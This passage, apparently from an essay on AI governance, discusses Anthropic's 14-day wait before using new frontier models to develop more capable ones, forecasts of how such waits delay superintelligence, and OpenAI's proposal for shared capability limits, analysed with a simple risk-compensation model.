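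Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse.

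Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h.

The delay is good evidence that a lab will give up time for safety while rivals are close behind. It is weaker evidence against risk compensation, because a lab that compensates would also wait when its safeguards were inadequate (in the lab-choice model, C is low when S is low). In January, Anthropic will decide what the improved safeguards allow it to train, and later it will decide what to release. Those decisions will be a more direct test. If it trains the same model it had planned for November, the six weeks of safety work will be a net gain in safety. If it trains a more ambitious model because the safeguards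 are better, some of that gain will go into capability.

### Shared limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement could help competing labs hold back together when each would lose by holding back alone.

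How much safety the proposal would bring depends on whether its limits are a real cap. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its call for "evolving limits" and considers this a fancy way of saying there are none. That seems too harsh, because a moving limit can still keep risk much lower than competition would. If a regulator allowed a release only when the chance of survival was at least 90%, a single lab in the lab-choice model could choose C up to about 0.1 × S. At S = 4, survival would be 90% instead of 47%.

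However, under such a rule, further safety work allows more capability without making survival more likely. If S rises from 4 to 10, the permitted C rises from 0.42 to 1.05 and the chance of survival stays at 90%, whereas it would have reached 96% if C had not increased. The risk also accumulates over successive releases. If each carried an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving seven would be 48%. A rule based on safeguards would therefore have to become stricter with each generation to keep the total risk from growing.

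Lifland prefers to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, and is more skeptical of rules that block a model until its safety improves. Risk compensation is one reason to agree with him. A limit on computing power doesn't loosen when a company presents better evidence of safety, so the company can't exchange the safety gain for a larger training run. But the limit also holds back companies with excellent safeguards, and better methods can still make models more capable with the same computing power.
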